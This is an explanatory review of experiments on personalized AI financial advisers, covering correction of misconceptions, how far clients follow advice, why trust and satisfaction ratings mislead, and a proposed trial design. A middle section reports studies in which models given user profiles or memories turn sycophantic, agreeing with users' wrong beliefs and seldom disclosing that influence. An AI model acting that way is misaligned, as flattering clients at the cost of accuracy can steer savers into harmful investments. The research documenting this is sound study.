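In the first experiment, with 239 participants, belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement that the same person strongly believed, such as "cats are better pets than dogs". The difference was about 18 points after adjusting for how strongly people held each belief at the start. Most participants ended up near neutral instead of disagreeing with the misconception. The change was still present ten days later among the 114 people who came back, about 41% of those eligible.

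The second experiment tested what caused the difference. One group talked with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and another with a chatbot instructed to discuss the belief and stay neutral. A third group wrote down their reasons without a chatbot, and a fourth did an unrelated task. Compared with the unrelated task, the first chatbot lowered average belief by 49 points, while neither neutral discussion nor writing had a detectable effect on the average.

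Neutral discussion strengthened some people's belief in the misconceptions. Belief grew by at least 5 points in 11% of people after the unrelated task, 20% after writing and 28% after the neutral chat. GPT-4o was unreliable on these topics, and its answers on average agreed with several of the misconceptions.

In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino reports that So described the weaker chatbot as an off-the-shelf model. But it was instructed not to push the user in any direction, and an ordinary chatbot may not have that instruction. The result applies most directly to an adviser instructed to respect whatever the client says. Such an instruction is tempting in a personalized product, but it should not cover the client's factual errors.

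The third experiment varied how technical the replies were. Participants rated their financial knowledge on a seven-level scale, and matched replies were written for the level they chose. At the lowest level, the chatbot had to avoid even the word "stocks", and at the highest it could use graduate-level finance. Matched replies lowered belief by 54 points. Replies at least three levels too simple lowered it by 29 points less, and participants found them less convincing. Replies at least three levels too advanced did about as well as matched ones.

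This is evidence for tailoring advice to what a client knows as well as to what she wants, but two features of the experiment weaken it. Only people who rated their knowledge as average or better could receive replies three levels below their own, and in the first experiment less knowledgeable people changed their minds more. Some of the 29-point gap may reflect this difference in who was in each group. The researchers also excluded anyone who sent fewer than three relevant messages, which removed 117 of 214 people from the matched group but only 19 of 119 from the too-simple one. If everyone excluded had kept their original belief, the average correction would be about 25 points in the matched group and 22 in the too-simple group, almost eliminating the advantage of matching.

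In the second experiment, the same filter applied only to the correcting chatbot, but the result still holds. Under the same pessimistic assumption, the 49 points fall to about 38.

A builder can safely conclude that an adviser shouldn't talk down to knowledgeable clients, and can add a field for knowledge to the profile. The nurse's entry, "Experience: none", would prompt the model to explain what a bond is. All three experiments measured only what people said they believed, so they don't show whether a changed belief leads to a changed portfolio.

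### A conversation that left donations unchanged

People can like an adviser and still do what they would have done anyway. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. If a participant won, the researchers would divide the prize as that participant had chosen. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it.

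Participants rated the AI well above the human advisers, but average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% range for the difference between the AI and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more with the AI, so the AI almost certainly didn't make people much more generous and may have made them less generous.

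The contrast with the other experiments more likely arose because nobody had told these advisers which choice to encourage than because real money was involved, since the pension and fund choices also affected people's pay. The AI openly or implicitly approved of what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the sums it named averaged £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers.

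The average suggestions from the AI and the humans differed by less than £1, so donations in the two groups would have been almost the same even if everyone had followed the advice exactly. The similarity in donations therefore can't show that people ignore AI advice.

How far people follow advice may also depend on its subject. Most people can decide how generous to be without help, but few can work out in their heads whether a 2-unit charge and a 9% fee beat a 6-unit charge and a 3% fee, so advice can sway them more on fees. Choosing what share of a portfolio to hold in stocks probably falls between the two, because it depends partly on facts about markets and partly on how the client feels about losses.

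A personalized adviser should recommend what the client's profile implies. If it abandons that recommendation as soon as the client leans the other way, even an accurate profile will make little difference. A tester can check for this by scripting a client who has a house deposit due next spring but says she likes the idea of a stock fund, and seeing whether the adviser changes its recommendation.

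### From a mistaken answer to the portfolio

Combining two of these results gives a rough idea of what one slip in the interview could cost. In the scripted test by Bakshi and colleagues, a client who picked the neighbouring risk statement by mistake moved the recommended stock share by 33.5 points. With a pass-through of 37%, her actual stock share would move by

33.5 × 0.37 = 12.4 points

If an investor with $50,000 partly follows advice that mistakenly treats her as more willing to take risks than she is, she puts about $6,200 too much into stocks. In a repeat of 2008, she would lose about $2,300 more than she would have with the right advice. If she followed the mistaken advice completely, the extra loss would be $6,200.

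The pension experiment offers a partial check, because a 40-point gap in the advised share of high-risk products moved choices there by 13.7 points.

The 12-point figure is only a rough estimate. The two studies used different models, and one had profiles of US households while the other had Korean employees. The employees had already chosen a portfolio and could see it on the screen, which probably anchored them. Clients who have never invested have no such anchor and may follow the advice more closely. They are perhaps also the most likely to misread the question. If the people who make the most mistakes also follow the advice most closely, multiplying the two averages understates the damage. Using the 53% pass-through from the fund experiment would raise the estimate to about 18 points.

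Both studies also looked at advice given once. If a client came back every month, received the same mistaken recommendation and moved 37% of the remaining way toward it each time, she would have moved 84% of the way after four visits. Nobody has tested whether people behave like this. If a product invests the money itself when the client taps "accept", all 33.5 points reach the portfolio at once.

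## What users' trust and satisfaction reveal about advice quality

Satisfaction ratings are easier to collect than measurements of pass-through, which require an experiment. But a rise in satisfaction after user profiles are added to an adviser does not show that the profiles are working. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, participants gave the adviser similar ratings with and without their profile, and they preferred an extroverted adviser that did not visibly improve their decisions.

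### Feeling understood

Advice is actually personalized if it changes when a relevant fact about the client changes. Perceived personalization is the client's feeling that the adviser understands her. If an adviser opens with "As a nurse whose car lease ends next year" and then recommends its usual stock fund, the advice may feel personal even though it isn't. If it puts $7,000 in a savings account because her lease is ending but doesn't mention the car, it has used her profile, but she may think the advice is standard.

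*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of how personalization affects ratings, studied relationship advice rather than financial advice. It had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice on five consecutive days. The first group's chatbot had no information about them, the second group's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third's received a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in. Both personalized groups rated the chatbot 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations higher than the first group did for knowing them and tailoring its answers, but they did not find it detectably more competent, useful or appropriate.

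Ratings of competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points a day in all three groups. A builder who introduced profiles on the first day and checked again on the fifth would see a gain of more than half a point and could wrongly credit the profiles, when people had just got used to the chatbot. On the first day, the personalized groups were less inclined to take the advice than the control group. The memory group's chatbot had no memories yet, only an instruction to personalize, so the instruction itself may have made people less willing to take the advice.

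Ratings also depend heavily on who gives them. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) tested AI messages adapted to the reader's personality. Differences between people accounted for 54% to 81% of the variation in 16 of 17 ratings, and whether a particular message was adapted had no detectable link to how its reader rated it. Expectations probably matter too. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people expected a word-puzzle system to perform better after hearing that it was adaptive. Calling an AI adviser "personalized for you" might also raise users' expectations, even if the adviser ignores their profiles.

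### Why hindsight is little help

Economists call something a "credence good" if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. Much financial advice is a credence good because the client sees only one outcome and never learns what other advice would have brought. With retirement savings, even that outcome is decades away.

Suppose an adviser tells the chef, who needs a house deposit in two years, to put all the money for it in stocks. If stocks return 8% a year on average with a volatility of 18%, they will have gained value after two years about seven times in ten. Most clients given this bad advice would therefore be satisfied with it, while those sensibly told to use a savings account would see the gains they had missed.

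Clients can check some things immediately, such as whether the adviser has their debts right, but people don't always check what they could. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a short calculation would have shown which fund was worse, but most people chose that fund when a chatbot promoted it.

### One recommendation in three styles

If clients can't judge the substance of advice, their ratings may depend on how it sounds. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 285 US adults. Each participant read four cases about people facing financial decisions, on topics such as credit card debt, emergency savings and travel insurance. Each case came with one piece of advice, which the participant rated on ten seven-point scales.

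The researchers prompted ChatGPT to write each piece of advice as a neutral AI assistant. They then rewrote it by hand in the measured style of a financial planner and in the chatty style of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning the same. Some participants saw a true source label, some saw a false one, and some saw no label.

Participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of the ten scales. The gap was 0.39 standard deviations for how well the advice fitted the person's situation, 0.27 for overall quality and 0.23 for willingness to rely on it. With a gap of 0.39, a randomly chosen rating of the planner version would be higher than one of the AI version about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. For any given person, every version made the same recommendation, so the difference in perceived fit came from the writing.

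The gap in perceived fit was larger (0.60) when nobody saw a label, so distrust of AI doesn't explain the preference. False labels raised the AI text's ratings for fit and quality by 0.42 each. But a true label raised its rating for fit almost as much (0.40), so for fit, the presence of a label may have mattered more than its content.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) followed in September and appears to analyze data from the same 285 people in more detail. It confirms the effect of style but finds no evidence that a label's effect depends on the style of the advice, which makes the August results on false labels less certain. An "expert" label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. In a separate task, participants compared all three versions of advice on a new case, and 47% ranked the planner's style first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's. Only 7%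 said the displayed source had influenced their ranking.

The ratings in the September analysis also move together closely. Style, label, type of decision and familiarity with the situation explained 10% of the variation in ratings of overall quality, 11% in trust and 15% in willingness to rely on the advice. Adding people's other ratings of the same advice raised those figures to 69%, 76% and 83%. The researchers interpret this as a chain in which judgments of the message and its source influence perceived quality, which influences trust and then reliance. But the figures would look much the same if people answered every question from one overall impression. A builder therefore shouldn't count high scores for trust, usefulness and satisfaction as three separate pieces of evidence.

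People's ratings of the advice were linked about as strongly to their familiarity with the situation as to the planner's style. People who were one standard deviation more familiar with a situation rated the advice's clarity and fit 0.32 standard deviations higher, while the planner's style added 0.33. An adviser could therefore score well just because clients mostly ask about familiar problems.

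The "planner" was the researchers' imitation, and a prompt could probably produce the same style, so the experiment doesn't show that human planners communicate better than AI. Three independent readers found possibly important extra information in five of the eight sets of advice, mostly in the forum versions, so the content was not perfectly constant. More importantly, every version gave the recommendation the researchers intended, so nobody received bad advice and we can't tell from the ratings whether people would have noticed it.

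### Warmth, trust and the sense of risk

An older experiment gave people bad advice. In *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, Hildebrand and Bergner (2020) compared scripted chatbots that predate current LLMs with an online form with the same questions in the same order. On a seven-point scale, emotional trust averaged 3.3 for the form, 3.9 for a plain chatbot and 4.4 for one that added emoticons and remarks such as "Great, thanks!"

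In a later experiment, researchers offered each of 154 private investors a portfolio opposite to their risk profile, so cautious people were offered mostly stocks. Among those who had used the friendly chatbot, 73% accepted it, compared with 40% of those who had used the form. The chatbot also earned more trust, so a builder choosing by trust ratings would have picked the version that led more people into the wrong portfolio. In another experiment, where the portfolio matched the client's risk profile, chatbot users put 63% of a stake into it and form users put in 56%. Warmth seems to make people more likely to accept the adviser's recommendation, whether or not it suits them.

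*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) examined which human-like features matter. In the study, 1,256 people, more than 90% of them in the US, had a guided conversation with a simulated adviser that ended in an investment recommendation. The adviser had eight designs, which varied its picture (a human photo or a computer), its name (David or a bot number) and its writing style (friendly or machine-like). On a seven-point scale of how human the adviser seemed, friendly writing raised the rating by 0.29 points and the human photo by 0.20, while the name made no difference.

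None of the designs detectably changed trust. People who found the adviser more human did trust it more, though. Each extra point of human-likeness came with 0.40 points more emotional trust and 0.22 points more trust in the adviser's competence. If the second link is causal, friendly writing would raise trust in competence by

0.29 × 0.22 = 0.06 points

which is too little for even this experiment to detect reliably. The link may not be causal at all, since people who trust readily may also be quicker to see a chatbot as human.

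Participants who trusted the adviser's competence more saw the investment as less risky, by 0.32 points for each point of trust. The results also differed by self-rated financial knowledge. Among people with little knowledge, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with 0.09 points less perceived risk through greater trust in competence. Among knowledgeable people, this indirect effect was weaker (0.06 points), and human-likeness was also directly associated with higher perceived risk, by 0.16 points for each point. These links are small, and the measured variables together explained only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk. But a human-like adviser doesn't make an investment safer, so any reassurance novices take from that human-likeness is misplaced.

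### When a stored profile makes the model agree

Ratings can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, and personalization may make this tendency worse. Suppose the chef's profile says he "sees himself as a bold investor", and he asks whether a stock fund is all right for the deposit. The right answer is no because of his deadline. A sycophantic model might use his self-image as a reason to say yes, and he would probably like that answer better.

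Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether giving models information about a user makes them more agreeable. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 queries each on average, and a model condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

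| Model | Sycophantic answers with no information about the user | Change with the full conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

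For three of the models, a short profile did more harm than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, caused this. GPT 5.1, the newest model in the test, was unaffected, so the problem isn't inevitable. None of the ten conflicts was about investing.

The only test here that concerns finance found large effects. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, gave models questions about company filings along with invented user beliefs and preferences that pointed to a wrong answer. On one set of questions, GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time without this material and 49% with it in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 83% to 24%. When a memory tool supplied the material instead, GPT-5.2 scored 79% and Gemini 3 Pro 39%. GPT-5.2's accuracy did not fall when the user openly disputed its answer.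 With the preferences in the prompt, it acknowledged their influence in only about a quarter of its answers, so a user would seldom have known about it.

The researchers wrote each preference to mislead, so an ordinary profile should do less harm. Finding a figure in a filing also differs from advising a saver, and nobody appears to have run the same test on personal financial advice.

General tests of memory suggest that the problem can start when a model saves what users say. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems gave in to users' misconceptions more than models that read the full chat history, and that extracting the memories contributed substantially. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes how a model can accept a user's claim, write it into the user's profile and rely on it later, when the original conversation is no longer available. In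 a financial profile, "wants funds run by stock pickers because she thinks they earn more" could become "stock pickers earn more".

*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of stored entries that can lead a model to agree with the user: strong beliefs, self-image and claimed expertise. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds cases where the model agrees with the user about a memory it doesn't have. This would matter if the nurse said "as I told you, I have six months of savings" when her profile records none.

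The effect of personalization on a model's judgment depends on the model's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models and found that in personal advice, personalization made them both more emotionally supportive and more willing to challenge how users framed their problems. In debates, however, models gave up their positions more often when users pushed back with personal arguments. An AI financial adviser could go from giving personal advice to debating as soon as the client starts to argue.

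Removing the profile would also remove information the adviser needs. The model has to judge when an entry is relevant, which *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests by checking whether models ignore, limit, update or use a memory as appropriate. The chef's boldness should count somewhat when he invests for retirement, but not when he asks about the deposit. Zhao and colleagues had a second model remove misleading preferences before the main model saw them, which brought GPT-5.2 back up to 67%, well short of 87%. A builder can make this filtering easier by storing what the client wants separately from what she believes about markets, and by leaving the beliefs out of the prompt for factual questions.

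### The case for winning trust

Trust can still help users. *First impressions of a financial AI assistant* points out that someone who distrusts a competent, well-meaning adviser may miss the benefits or have to spend effort getting them elsewhere. Many people who could use financial advice have no human adviser, and they may abandon a cold or confusing chatbot before it has asked about their debts. A client who never comes back also can't correct an outdated profile.

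A simple calculation shows how much this can matter:

average benefit per client = share who follow the advice × what following it is worth

Suppose an adviser's recommendations are worth $500 a year to anyone who follows them, but only 20% of users do. The average benefit across all users is $100. A friendlier adviser whose recommendations are worth $400 helps more if 40% follow them, because the average rises to $160. But if following the advice costs people $400 a year, doubling the share who follow it from 20% to 40% doubles the average loss from $80 to $160. Trust increases both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, so a trust rating can't show whether the advice is good.

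### What to ask users, and what to measure another way

Ratings work best for things that clients know better than anyone else, such as whether their profile is right, whether they understood the explanation, what the adviser failed to ask and whether they would come back. A low score for clarity is a good reason to rewrite an answer. Clients' answers to "Does this advice suit you?" are less reliable, because in the vignette experiment they changed when only the writing style changed.

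It also helps to distinguish advice that pleases people from advice they think will help. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters ranked pieces of advice twice, first by what the person asking would most want to hear now and then by what would help them make progress. A builder could use the same two questions to find answers that please clients but work against their interests. The second ranking is still a prediction, so the builder would also need to check what clients go on to do.

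The builder should test whether a profile improves perceived quality by randomly assigning clients to an adviser with or without it, describing both versions in the same words and comparing ratings after the same number of sessions. Even then, a higher rating shows only that people like the profiled version more, not that their investments suit them better. Builders therefore shouldn't use ratings to decide which model gives better advice or whether an adviser is safe to release, but they can reasonably use them to choose between two versions that have done equally well on a separate test of people's decisions.

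## Designing a test of whether personalization helps

The decision to release a personalized adviser should depend on whether clients decide better when it uses their profile than when it doesn't. No established standard exists for testing this. The procedure proposed here draws on the strengths and gaps of the experiments described so far. It takes several hundred people, so the builder should first run the checks that need only the model and fix any problems they reveal. These checks involve changing one profile field at a time and repeating the advice with each of a client's two risk answers.

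### Four versions of the profile

Every participant completes the same interview. A computer then assigns each person at random to one of four arms, which differ only in what the adviser reads before it gives advice:

- No profile: only what the client types when asking for advice.
- Verified profile: a correct profile, which a person has checked and the client has approved.
- Interview profile: the one the adviser wrote from its own interview.
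- Borrowed profile: one that describes somebody else.

The invented results below assume average decision scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and −0.10 for the four arms, in that order.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Verified minus no profile | Value of accurate tailoring | 0.30 |
| Verified minus interview | Loss from the interview | 0.10 |
| Interview minus no profile | Gain from the profile as the product writes it | 0.20 |
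| No profile minus borrowed | Harm of a wrong profile | 0.20 |

If even the verified profile doesn't help, either the model doesn't use it or the task doesn't depend on it, and improving the interview wouldn't help. If the verified profile helps and the interview profile doesn't, the interview needs fixing. If clients with a borrowed profile do as well as those with a verified one, the content of the profile makes no difference.

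All participants go through the interview because questions about debts and deadlines may improve a person's choice even if the adviser never sees the answers. Interviewing everyone also lets random assignment spread confused participants evenly across the groups, which the Tokyo and Glasgow comparison of successful and failed interviews could not do. However, the design can't show whether the interview itself helps. Testing that would require a fifth group that fills in a short form instead.

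A profile can change both the recommendation and how persuasive it sounds. Rahman and colleagues separated these effects by fixing the recommendation and varying only the personal arguments for it. A builder can partly separate them by recording each recommendation and scoring it by the same standard as the client's choice.

In a role-play, the verified profile comes from the answer key. With real savers, someone has to check balances and debts against statements and ask the risk question again on another day. Only the saver can confirm her risk tolerance, so "verified" there means only that she gave a consistent answer after an explanation.

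### The ethics of a wrong profile

Using the borrowed profile means deliberately giving people bad advice. This is defensible if no savings depend on the decision, an ethics committee has approved the plan, and participants know beforehand that some of them will get advice based on wrong information. Afterwards, the researchers should show each person the advice their own profile would have produced. They should do this even if the task is hypothetical, because the chats that corrected misconceptions in Ross, So and Lo's experiment still had an effect ten days later. They should also exclude anyone about to make the same decision for real, such as a saver whose house deposit is due.

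The substitute profile should be fictional, because the adviser may quote it to the participant and a real one could reveal a stranger's debts. It should also differ from the participant's own profile on something important, such as the deadline, since two savers picked at random may be much alike. Replacing the whole profile introduces a bigger error than most interviews would. To estimate the harm of a typical error, the builder could give some participants an adviser that uses their own profile with one entry changed.

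Small payments tied to people's choices make them take more care, but the payments have to reward choices that suit the client. Choi and colleagues paid a bonus based on simulated returns. That suited a study of how far people follow advice, but in a test of personalization it could reward a client for taking risks that don't suit her profile. Role-players can instead earn more for choices that fit their character. For real savers, the researchers could pick a few at random and invest $100 for each as that person chose.

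### Outcomes to fix in advance

The builder should publicly register one main measure of decision quality and the scoring rules before the first participant arrives. Bakshi and colleagues similarly fixed the prompts and sample for their audit's main test before they saw any results.

For a product that recommends a mix of stocks and savings, two planners could agree on an acceptable stock share for each verified profile without seeing what the client chose. The client's score is how many percentage points her choice falls outside that range. If the planners accept only 0% in stocks for the nurse's car money and she puts in 30%, she scores 30. The test should separately count serious mistakes, such as investing while owing money on a credit card at 22%.

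An adviser can improve the average decision and still give a returning client very different advice after one careless answer, so the test needs a separate measure of stability. The builder can get one by moving each participant's risk answer one step, asking the model again, and comparing the two sets of advice.

The average can also hide a group that the profile harms. The failure that *One Size Fits None* describes appears only across many clients' answers, so the builder needs separate results for groups such as people with low risk capacity, people under 40 and people who have never invested. The builder should choose these groups before the test, since the worst of twenty groups will look bad by chance alone.

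Ratings of trust and satisfaction should be reported separately from the decision score and never averaged into it. Otherwise, an adviser that users like could score well even when those users make bad decisions.

### How many people the test needs

The number of people in each arm depends on how much scores vary and how small a gain the builder wants to detect:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

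Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the gain. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, known as 80% power. The 2 accounts for chance variation in the averages of both arms.

If people rank k stocks at random, the standard deviation of Spearman's correlation with the expert's order is 1/√(k − 1). With four stocks, that is 1/√3, or about 0.58. To detect a gain of 0.2, the builder needs

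n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.333 / 0.04 ≈ 131

people per arm, or about 524 for all four, plus some to replace dropouts. Real rankings may vary more or less than random ones, so a pilot should check the 0.58.

Detecting a gain of 0.1, the same size as the invented loss from the interview, takes about 520 people per arm, roughly four times the 131 needed for a gain of 0.2. If the builder tests three of the comparisons and wants to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, the number needed for a gain of 0.2 rises to about 175 per arm. Detecting a fall in serious mistakes from 30% of clients to 20% takes about 290 per arm. A group that makes up a quarter of the sample would have only 33 people in each arm of 131, enough to detect a difference of 0.4 but not 0.2, so the builder should recruit extra people from the groups that matter most.

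One way to save people is to have each participant use two advisers. If r is the correlation between a person's two scores, the number needed is

n = 131 × (1 − r)

in total, compared with 262 for two separate arms. The saving is half even when r is zero, because each person supplies two scores. With r at 0.5, about 65 people are enough. But participants learn from the first adviser, and someone who has just found out what a cyclical stock is will rank the next set better. Each person therefore needs a new set of stocks and a random order of advisers. Comparing all four profiles this way would be tiring, and a client who meets her own profile and then a stranger's would probably notice.

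In the profile comparison in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, about 29 people each used both advisers. The researchers calculated power for the ratings but not for the rankings. For the rankings, a sample of 29 has about a 26% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.2 if r is zero, and 46% if r is 0.5. If r is zero, an observed gain must reach about 0.30 to be significant, so any significant result would overstate a true gain of 0.2 by at least half.

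Ranking more stocks also reduces the noise. With eight stocks, the standard deviation falls to 0.38 and the number of participants needed per arm falls to 56. This assumes that the profile helps as much with eight stocks as with four and that participants don't tire of discussing them.

### Role-play, small stakes and live products

| Setting | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
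| Role-play | All four comparisons, against a known answer key | Whether people can state their own wishes |
| Real savers, small stakes | Whether the interview works on real finances and doubts | What they would do with their life savings |
| Field trial | What clients do with their own money, over months | The harm of a deliberately wrong profile |

It makes sense to run these tests in order, since a role-play is inexpensive and an adviser that fails it shouldn't handle anyone's savings. The pension experiment by Choi and colleagues is a good model for the middle row. It had four groups of 100 employees, balanced by age and gender, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting data. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues shows that longer tests are feasible too.

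In a field trial, the company may limit what the researchers can vary. The German savings bank that worked with Yang and colleagues ruled out personalization by insisting that all customers in the same group receive identical advice, in case customers found out that others had been told something different. The trial's AI was a model that predicted loan defaults, not an LLM, and only 137 customers took part, according to HEC Paris.

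No published field trial or bank experiment appears to have randomized personalization in an LLM adviser. The closest is a trial registered by Lu (2025), *Robo-Advising Meets Large Language Models*, which runs until 2028 and has no published results. It includes 28,819 clients of a large Chinese brokerage, about half of whom receive lessons on telling a fund manager's skill from market movements. Some of the clients who receive lessons also get personalized advice from an LLM chatbot, while others get a rule-based chatbot, a human assistant or no chat. Because no group gets the same LLM without personal information, the trial can measure the effect of the chatbot as a whole but can't isolate the effect of personalization.

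The original design of a trial in a Chinese bank's app came closer to the right comparison. In *Robo‑Advising*, Jiang and colleagues (2023) planned to give one group portfolios calculated from each investor's preferences and everyone in another group the same portfolio. By February 2026 the registration had changed, and the comparison group now gets no recommendation. Any difference between the groups will therefore combine the effect of tailoring with the effect of getting advice at all. The registration does not mention an LLM.

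*Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice* (d'Astous and Voigt, 2026) describes a planned Canadian study comparing no advice, a human planner, a planner with AI, and AI alone, with about 500 consumers in each group. The study will test the effect of the source of advice, but not whether using a consumer's profile improves it. SaverLife's *Democratizing financial guidance* describes a non-profit's AI guide that uses members' goals and activity. Members with access to the guide were nearly 50% more likely to still be using the app after seven weeks than members without it. Because the comparison group had no guide, this result doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, and continued app use doesn't measure the quality of financial decisions.

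Live trials of ordinary robo-advisers can measure whether clients accept the recommended portfolio. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 4,645 savings contracts at a French firm. Some clients saw a chart showing what had influenced their risk score and how they compared with a typical client with that score. The chart didn't make them more likely to accept the recommendation. Firms can collect acceptance rates cheaply, but the rates don't show whether the clients who refused were right to.

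In *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed clients' risk profiles by changing only the order of the answer options. At a Chinese robo-adviser, 7,141 clients answered the same 11 questions, half with the most cautious options listed first and half with the boldest first. Listing the bold options first put 57% of clients in the highest risk category instead of 48%. Among clients who bought robo-advised products, it also raised the average investment in the firm's aggressive strategy by 3,280 yuan, compared with an average purchase of about 27,800 yuan, though this increase was only just distinguishable from zero. The experiment is the best field evidence that a small distortion in a profile can change how people invest. It can't show which group invested better, because nobody knows which order produced more accurate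 answers.

### When to withhold tailored advice

The results of the four arms can also help decide when the adviser should ignore a doubtful profile and give only general advice. If p is the chance that the profile is wrong, tailoring helps on average when

p < gain from a correct profile / (gain from a correct profile + harm from a wrong one)

With the invented results, the limit on the error rate is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60%, so a profile would be worth using even if half its entries were wrong. But if a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct entry does good, which is plausible for the date of a house purchase, the limit falls to 10%. The rules should therefore be strict about deadlines and debts and relaxed about tastes.

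| Trigger | What the adviser does | Cost to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, debts or emergency savings unknown | Gives general information and asks for the missing entry | No recommendation yet, and she may turn to a chatbot that answers at once |
| Two entries contradict each other | Asks which one holds before advising | Another question, and a delay if she has to check |
| She can't say how much risk she would accept | Recommends the cautious end of her range and tells her so | Lower expected growth |
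| She wants stocks for money due within two years | Declines to recommend them for that sum | A missed gain, in perhaps seven cases out of ten |

The cost of caution can build up unnoticed. If stocks earn 4 percentage points a year more than a safe account, someone who holds 30% in stocks when 60% would suit her gives up about $120 a year on every $10,000.

Rules that depend on a single answer about risk are fragile. At the robo-adviser that Yan and colleagues studied, a client who chose "4% return with no principal loss" went straight into the lowest risk category. Clients in this category cannot invest in stocks, according to slides on the same trial (Yan and colleagues, 2026). The category held 4.5% of clients who saw the cautious options first and 2.2% of those who saw the bold ones first, so the order of the options decided whether about one client in 44 could invest in stocks. The firm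 also makes most clients retake the survey before buying a product above their risk category, which gives anyone who wants the product a reason to answer more boldly.

The analysis must keep clients who trigger a rule in the results of their arm and score them on whatever they chose after the general advice. If it drops them, an adviser can raise its average score by turning away difficult cases.

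The release decision also needs a rule, written before the data arrive. A reasonable rule is to release the profile only if the interview arm beats the no-profile arm by more than chance would explain, serious mistakes are no more common, and no group named in advance does worse by more than a set margin. Otherwise, the builder can offer the adviser without the profile while fixing the profile. At 80% power, however, one in five advisers with a true gain of 0.2 would fail the first condition, and their clients would wait longer for advice that would have helped them.
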